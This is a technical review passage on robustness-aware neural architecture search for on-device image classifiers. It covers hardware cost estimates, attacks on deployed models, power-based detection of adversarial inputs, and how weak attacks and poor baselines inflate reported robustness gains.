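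A hardware-aware search uses measurements or models of how networks run on the target chip. Gambella and colleagues describe a common shortcut, a lookup table of each possible layer's latency on that chip. The search estimates a candidate's latency by adding up the entries for its layers. TAM-NAS has 22 blocks, ten widths and 16 positions, so at most 3,520 measurements would cover its more than 10³⁵ networks. A differentiable search can use its mixing weights to average the latencies, as it does with parameter counts. The summed latency is only an estimate, because a chip may run neighbouring layers partly at the same time or keep their data in fast memory.

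The search can also include the number of bits. Gambella and colleagues list results from a search by Zniber and colleagues that accounted for quantization. Its 8-bit network had 88.5% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10. Its 4-bit network had 86.0%, but the product of its energy and latency was 60% lower. Robustness was not tested, so it is unclear how the lower precision affected accuracy under attack.

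### Which costs robust searches have included

"Robust" has several meanings in hardware-aware search. For chips that store weights as analogue quantities, it usually means tolerating noise in the hardware. On these chips, drifting weights can reduce a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy from 93.75% to chance within 1,000 seconds. But a network that tolerates random errors in its weights may still fail when an attacker alters the pixels of an input image. The table shows examples from Gambella and colleagues' survey.

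| Search | Kind of robustness | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|
| RoHNAS | adversarial perturbations | energy, latency and memory on a specialised chip |
| NADAR | adversarial perturbations | FLOPs |
| ANAS | adversarial perturbations | multiply-adds |
| NAX | noise in analogue hardware | energy and latency |
| ERSAM | background noise in speech | latency and energy on a phone |

RoHNAS (Marchisio et al., 2022) is the only search in the survey that combines adversarial robustness with energy and latency. It uses NSGA-II to search convolutional networks and capsule networks, whose units output small vectors that also describe an object's position and orientation. The search took about 2,000 GPU hours. The listed CIFAR-10 network uses 38.6 millijoules and takes 4.5 milliseconds per image. It needs 11.9 megabytes of memory, which is fine for a phone but far too much for most microcontrollers.

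Gambella and colleagues list this network's accuracy under adversarial noise as 86.07%, but they don't name the attack or the perturbation budget. The adversarially trained mobile-sized networks in earlier sections reached about 45% to 55% under PGD-20 or AutoAttack at 8/255, so this figure must come from a much weaker attack or be a clean accuracy. The 86.07% figure can't be used to compare RoHNAS with the other searches.

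No search in the survey, including ProARD with its FLOPs limit, combines adversarial robustness with latency or energy on an actual phone or microcontroller. A designer who needs a robust network that runs fast on a device could take an existing robust search and replace its FLOPs or parameter objective with latency estimated from a table, but would need to test the resulting balance between robustness and latency.

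Gambella and colleagues propose a broader framework, HERCULES, that would treat clean accuracy, each measure of hardware use and each kind of robustness as separate objectives, each with an optional hard limit. For example, the search might reject every network that takes more than 50 milliseconds to run or falls below 45% accuracy under a specified attack, then return the Pareto front of the rest. HERCULES also includes learning new tasks after installation and using less computation on easy images. It is a plan for future searches and has no experimental results.

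### When the attacker has a copy

An app that runs a network on a phone has to deliver the network to that phone, which can give attackers the weights they need for a white-box attack even if the company never publishes them. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on attacks against such networks. The largest study it describes covered more than 200,000 Android apps. Of the models they targeted, the researchers could extract 49% directly from the app packages, or 34% if each distinct model is counted once. More elaborate methods that read a running device's memory or measured its hardware often failed on real apps.

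Having the weights can make an attack much more effective. In another study in the review, PGD attacks with access to the gradients succeeded 89% of the time on models from real apps, compared with 10% for black-box attacks. The gap can be smaller. Huckelberry and colleagues had no access to their target's weights, yet their perturbations turned more than half of the CIFAR-10 network's correct answers into wrong ones. Hiding the weights can help, but accuracy under white-box attack is the safer figure to use for a product.

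An attacker with one copy of the network can compute perturbations on an ordinary computer for every device that runs it, without access to the other devices. Huckelberry and colleagues add that many embedded devices are difficult or impossible to update, so a weakness may last as long as the hardware. Even if each device had its own ProARD subnet, a perturbation computed for one might work on others because the subnets share weights.

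Attackers can also target the battery. Phone chips save energy by skipping zeros in a network's features, and some inputs leave fewer zeros to skip. In one study, such inputs increased battery use without reducing accuracy, so energy measured on ordinary images is not a worst case. Tsiatsikas and colleagues give the increase as 14% to 21% in one place and 25% in another.

About a third of the attack papers in the review concern adversarial inputs, but none of the 44 defence papers does. Half of the defences try to prevent theft of the model, for example by running its most sensitive layers in a protected part of the processor. The search terms may partly explain the lack of papers on adversarial defences, because they required phrases such as "on-device inference" or "TinyML". A paper on adversarial training for MobileNets could easily contain no such phrase.

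### Detecting attacks from power consumption

A device can also check for adversarial inputs without changing the network. *AdvScan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2026) does this by measuring the power a microcontroller draws. An adversarial image activates the network's units in an unusual pattern, which slightly changes the power consumption.

1. Before deployment, run known clean inputs from each class and record the power consumption during one layer.
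2. Filter out most of the noise, pick one recording per class as a template, and measure how closely the other recordings match it.
3. For each new input, compare its recording with the template for the class that the network predicts.
4. Raise an alarm if the match is so unusual that a clean input would produce it less than once in 100,000 times.

The device can hold back its answer until the check is complete, which adds a delay. Alternatively, a second microcontroller can run the check while the first continues, but then the device may act on a wrong answer before the alarm is raised.

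Paul and Zuzak tested the detector AdvScan on image and speech networks running on two microcontrollers, using FGSM, PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks. It detected 99.984% of the adversarial inputs, missing 40, and raised no false alarms. These figures imply that roughly 68,000 of the 318,400 test inputs were clean, so the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as one in 23,000. At that rate, a camera that takes 30 images per second would produce almost five false alarms an hour.

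The method needs no adversarial training and doesn't affect the network's clean accuracy, but it requires adding a resistor to the power supply and a converter to record the voltage across it. The useful signal is at about 26 megahertz. The external converter used in the tests takes 105 million samples per second, fast enough to record that signal directly, while the microcontrollers' built-in converters take only about 5 million.

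The templates work for only one combination of network and device, so an engineer has to record new ones after changing either. Ageing hardware can also cause false alarms, and AdvScan cannot distinguish a fault from an attack. A phone would be harder to monitor than these microcontrollers, since it runs many other programs that affect its power consumption.

The three attacks in the test try only to change the network's answer. An attacker who knows about the detector could also try to keep power consumption close to normal, which would be a much harder test of the detector.

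## Whether the reported gains come from the search

A network found by architecture search can score higher than others for reasons that have little to do with the search. It may be larger or better trained, the attack used to test it may be too weak, or the baseline may be poor.

### What a fair comparison needs

To credit the search, an experiment has to rule out the other explanations:

- Every network gets the same training method, training images and number of epochs. A robust teacher alone raised MobileNetV3's accuracy under PGD-20 by 1.9 points.
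- The networks match in both parameters and FLOPs. ARNAS and NADAR have almost the same number of parameters, but ARNAS has 1.8 times the FLOPs.
- The search competes with random architectures from the same search space. If these do equally well, the credit belongs to the people who designed the space.
- The researchers train each network several times from different random starting weights (seeds) and report how much the results vary.
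- The final test uses a stronger attack than the search did. Otherwise the search may simply have found networks on which its own attack fails.

The random baseline also needs as many attempts as the search. Suppose ten networks are equally robust, and their measured robust accuracies differ only by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of the ten will score about 0.8 points above its true accuracy on average. A search that reports its best of ten would therefore beat a single random network by about 0.8 points on average, even though the network it chose is no more robust.

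Searches are partly random too, so a second run can return a different architecture. Ou and colleagues ran the ARNAS search four times but did not publish how much accuracy varied between the runs.

### How weak attacks inflate robust accuracy

ABanditNAS-10 is the clearest example in Ou and colleagues' comparison. Their table compares it with DARTS, using the same adversarial training and a perturbation budget of 8/255.

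| Attack | ABanditNAS-10 | DARTS |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.6% | 85.2% |
| FGSM | 81.3% | 58.7% |
| PGD-20 | 50.5% | 50.5% |
| PGD-100 | 45.7% | 49.3% |
| PGD with automatic step size | 29.3% | 48.3% |
| All of AutoAttack | 16.0% | 46.8% |

Judged by PGD-20 alone, ABanditNAS-10 would look like a clear improvement over DARTS, with equal robustness and 5.5 points higher accuracy on clean images. Setting the attack's step size automatically accounted for much of the drop in its measured robust accuracy, and the other three attacks in AutoAttack lowered it by another 13 points.

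For every other network in the comparison, AutoAttack accuracy was between 2.6 and 4.2 points below PGD-20 accuracy. PGD-20 is therefore a rough guide for most networks, but the exceptions can't be identified from PGD-20 accuracy alone. One warning sign is a large drop in accuracy when the attack takes more steps. Going from 20 to 100 steps lowered ABanditNAS-10's accuracy by 4.8 points and no other network's by more than 1.2.

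ABanditNAS-10 kept 68% to 70% accuracy on adversarial images computed on three other networks, so this kind of test did not reveal its problem. ARNAS's 52.7% accuracy under AutoAttack is therefore much better evidence that misleading gradients do not explain its robustness than its good results on images computed on other networks, which Ou and colleagues cite as proof.

A weak attack can even change which network appears more robust. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, ARNAS had 50.0% accuracy under FGSM, and a hand-designed WideResNet had 27.8%. Ou and colleagues conclude that searched networks can keep their advantage on harder tasks. Under the stronger PGD-20 attack, however, ARNAS had 21.5% accuracy and the WideResNet had 24.8%.

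### Testing at more than one budget

Strong tests take far more computation, which is one reason searches rely on weak ones. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, counted the forward and backward passes that AutoAttack makes through a network. For a CIFAR-10 network with 51% robust accuracy, it made about 5,070 passes per image, whereas PGD-20 makes 40.

They propose replacing the single budget with a curve of robust accuracy across budgets. For each image, several attacks search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's answer, and the evaluation keeps the smallest one found. Robust accuracy at any budget is the share of images whose smallest perturbation is larger than that budget. If four images have smallest perturbations of 1/255, 3/255, 6/255 and 10/255, robust accuracy is 75% at 2/255, 50% at 4/255 and 25% at 8/255.

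An algorithm chooses the attacks by starting with none and repeatedly adding the passes that bring the most improvement per pass. Scionis and colleagues built their attack sets on 17 robust networks and tested them on 13 others, using 1,000 images for each.

At the usual L∞ budgets, AutoAttack was still slightly stronger than the new attack set, which gave robust accuracies 0.2 points higher on average even with 12,000 passes per image. AutoAttack therefore remains a good test at 8/255, but rankings can change at other budgets. When Scionis and colleagues varied the L∞ budget, all ten of their ImageNet networks moved at least two places in the ranking.

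Rankings also depend on how the test measures a perturbation. Two of the CIFAR-10 networks are ResNet-18s from the same earlier study, one trained against L∞ perturbations and the other against perturbations of limited Euclidean length. Under AutoAttack with an L∞ budget of 8/255, the first had 57.6% accuracy and the second had 44.1%. With a Euclidean budget of 0.5, the second did better, with 77.1% against 65.7%. Both have the same architecture, so calling an architecture "robust" means little unless one also specifies how the network was trained and attacked.

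The curves could also reduce the computation a search needs. Extra passes can only lower a measured curve, so if a candidate's curve after 4,000 passes is below the full curve of the best network so far, the search can reject it without further testing. However, all the attacks in the set need gradients, so the curves could overstate the robustness of networks that mask their gradients, such as those with rounded activations.

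### Searched networks without adversarial training

Devaguptapu, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *On Adversarial Robustness*, compared searched and hand-designed networks after ordinary training to measure the effect of architecture alone. The table shows some of their CIFAR-10 results, with a ten-step PGD attack at 8/255. The last two rows are averages over four runs.

| Network | Clean accuracy | PGD-10 accuracy |
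|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 93.5% | 24.3% |
| DenseNet-169 | 94.7% | 26.2% |
| DARTS | 97.0% | 7.1% |
| NSGA-Net | 96.9% | 11.1% |
| Random networks from the DARTS space | 95.6% | 14.5% |
| Ensembles of small random networks | 93.8% | 21.7% |

Under FGSM, most of the searched networks did better than the hand-designed ones on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. On ImageNet and on Flowers-102, a set of flower photographs in 102 classes, the best network under FGSM was hand-designed. Devaguptapu and colleagues conclude that hand-designed networks become more robust than searched ones as the dataset grows or the task gets harder. Under PGD, hand-designed networks already led on the CIFAR datasets, so there was no such reversal.

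The ImageNet result depends heavily on DenseNet-169, the only hand-designed network that was more accurate under FGSM than the best searched network (61.9% compared with 59.6%). On average, the searched networks did better, with 55% compared with 46% for the hand-designed ones. (These figures count an answer as correct if the true class is among the network's top five.) Flowers-102 provides stronger evidence in favor of the hand-designed networks, which averaged 63% there, compared with 54% for the searched ones.

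The random networks are the closest thing here to a random-search baseline. On average, they were twice as robust as the DARTS network, which came from a search for clean accuracy, and they had fewer parameters, although their PGD accuracy had a standard deviation of 4.7 points. They were also 1.5 points less accurate on clean images, so their greater robustness may partly reflect a different balance between clean and adversarial accuracy.

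Devaguptapu and colleagues built the ensembles by dividing the 20 cells of a DARTS network among several small random networks, training each separately and combining their outputs with a small additional network. The attack targeted the whole ensemble. The ensembles were almost 12 points more accurate under PGD than the best of the three searched DARTS-type networks, and their results varied much less between runs. They had about a quarter as many parameters as ResNet-18 and were about as accurate on clean images, but slightly less robust.

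Some of this apparent robustness may come from failed attacks. Valentim and colleagues measured 0.0% accuracy for NSGA-Net under PGD-20 at the same budget, also after ordinary training. Yue and colleagues measured 6.6% for DARTS at 2/255, about the same as its accuracy here at four times that budget. Ordinary training makes some networks more confident than others, and overconfidence can make PGD fail.

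### Why adversarial training changes the order

Ordinary training does not optimize for distance between a network's decision boundary and the training images, so any accuracy the network keeps under attack is a side effect. Adversarial training moves the boundary deliberately, and robustness then depends on how well the architecture can fit perturbed images and how well that fit generalizes to new ones. Testing a network after ordinary training does not measure either.

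The rankings are different after adversarial training. In Devaguptapu and colleagues' tests without it, DenseNet-121 was 17 points more robust than DARTS under PGD. With it, Ou and colleagues measured 50.5% accuracy for both networks under PGD-20. ResNet-18 went from 17 points ahead of DARTS to 4.6 points behind, although Ou and colleagues' version of ResNet-18 probably shrank the images too early. Devaguptapu and colleagues' results are therefore not a reason to reject searched networks for adversarial training, or to expect random ones to do better.

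### Two small networks from different papers

Even among adversarially trained networks, the size of a gain depends on the baseline. Xie and colleagues include RobNet-small, which came from a search for robustness, in their comparison for TAM-NAS. Mousavi and colleagues tested MobileNetV3, which has slightly fewer parameters. Google developed it partly by architecture search, for clean accuracy and speed rather than robustness. All the results are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

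| Network | Training | Parameters | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobNet-small | PGD | 4.41 million | 78.1% | 48.3% |
| MobileNetV3 | TRADES | 4.21 million | 80.0% | 48.6% |
| MobileNetV3 | robust teacher | 4.21 million | 81.2% | 50.5% |

With TRADES, the standard phone network is 1.9 points more accurate on clean images and about equally robust. The 0.3-point difference under PGD-20 is well within the sampling error of about 0.7 points for two separate tests on 10,000 images. With a robust teacher, MobileNetV3 scores higher on both measures.

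Anyone who wanted a robust network with four million parameters could have matched RobNet-small's PGD-20 accuracy without a search for robustness. This does not prove that the search for RobNet was useless, because RobNet-small might also improve with TRADES or a teacher. The training method could also change how the networks rank, as it did when Huang, Lu and colleagues retrained the much larger RobNet-large-v2. In addition, each row is a single reported result with no AutoAttack figure.

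A proper test would need only 12 training runs, with each network trained three times with PGD and three times with TRADES. If each run took the 41 hours that Goldblum and colleagues needed for a smaller MobileNetV2, the test would take about three weeks on one graphics card.

### The ResNet-18 baseline for TAM-NAS

RobNet-small looks 20 points better than another baseline that Xie and colleagues list, a PreActResNet-18 with 60.8% clean accuracy and 28.0% accuracy under PGD-20. Those figures are far below the results for similar networks elsewhere.

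| Results from | Clean accuracy | PGD-20 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues | 60.8% | 28.0% |
| Ou and colleagues | 84.1% | 45.9% |
| Liu and Jin | 83.5% | 48.4% |
| Zhang and colleagues, TRADES weight of 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

The listed size of 3.42 million parameters is also wrong for a standard ResNet-18, which has about 11 million. The network could be a narrower version, but that would not explain its low accuracies, since Ye and colleagues' half-width ResNet-18 reached 77.3% clean accuracy and 47.3% under PGD.

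Another figure in the same row looks like an error. Xie and colleagues report that the network's accuracy under PGD-100 is 27.7% at 8/255 and 28.0% at 2/255. Accuracy should be much higher at 2/255, since the attack budget is a quarter of the size. For Lego-Net, the same change raised accuracy from 34.4% to 70.7%.

The MORAS row is also suspiciously low, with 60.0% clean accuracy and 34.6% under PGD-20. Liu and Jin reported 82.8% and 58.4% for their best network on CIFAR-10. Both rows may contain CIFAR-100 results by mistake. On CIFAR-100, Liu and Jin's most accurate MORAS network had 60.0% clean accuracy, and Ou and colleagues' ResNet-18 had 55.6%, with 21.4% under PGD-20. This is only a guess, and it would not explain the figure at 2/255.

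Lego-Net appears 7 points more robust than ResNet-18 if we use the listed baseline, but it is 11 points less robust if we use Ou and colleagues' figure for ResNet-18. Lego-Net does have only a fifth of ResNet-18's parameters. Ye and colleagues' quarter-width ResNet-18 has 0.7 million parameters, a third as many as Lego-Net. Its clean accuracy was 77.4%, 3 points lower than Lego-Net's, and its accuracy under PGD was 45.0%, 10 points higher.

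Lego-Net's weaker training probably explains much of this gap. Xie and colleagues don't report results for an ordinary ShuffleNetV2 or for random subnets of the same size, trained in the same way, so we can't tell how much the TAM-NAS search added.

### The gain at equal size under AutoAttack

In Ou and colleagues' 2024 comparison, PDARTS is a useful baseline because its search did not select for robustness. RACL, whose search did, has almost the same number of parameters and FLOPs. RACL's accuracy was 0.8 points higher than PDARTS's under PGD-20 but only 0.07 points higher under AutoAttack, a difference of seven test images out of 10,000. Its clean accuracy was 1.4 points lower.

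In a more favourable 2025 result, the architecture that Feng and colleagues chose with their training-free score led PDARTS by 1.5 points. Across these two comparisons, 0.1 to 1.5 points of the gain remain under AutoAttack at equal size. PDARTS led DARTS by more, 1.7 points, although neither of those searches considered robustness.

The networks with the larger gains are also larger. NADAR was 1.9 points more accurate than PDARTS under AutoAttack, with 29% more parameters and 27% more FLOPs. ARNAS's lead was 4.1 points, with 32% more parameters and 2.3 times the FLOPs. Much of that lead probably comes from ARNAS's hand-designed search space. Ou and colleagues did not train random architectures from that space, so it is unclear how much the search algorithm added.
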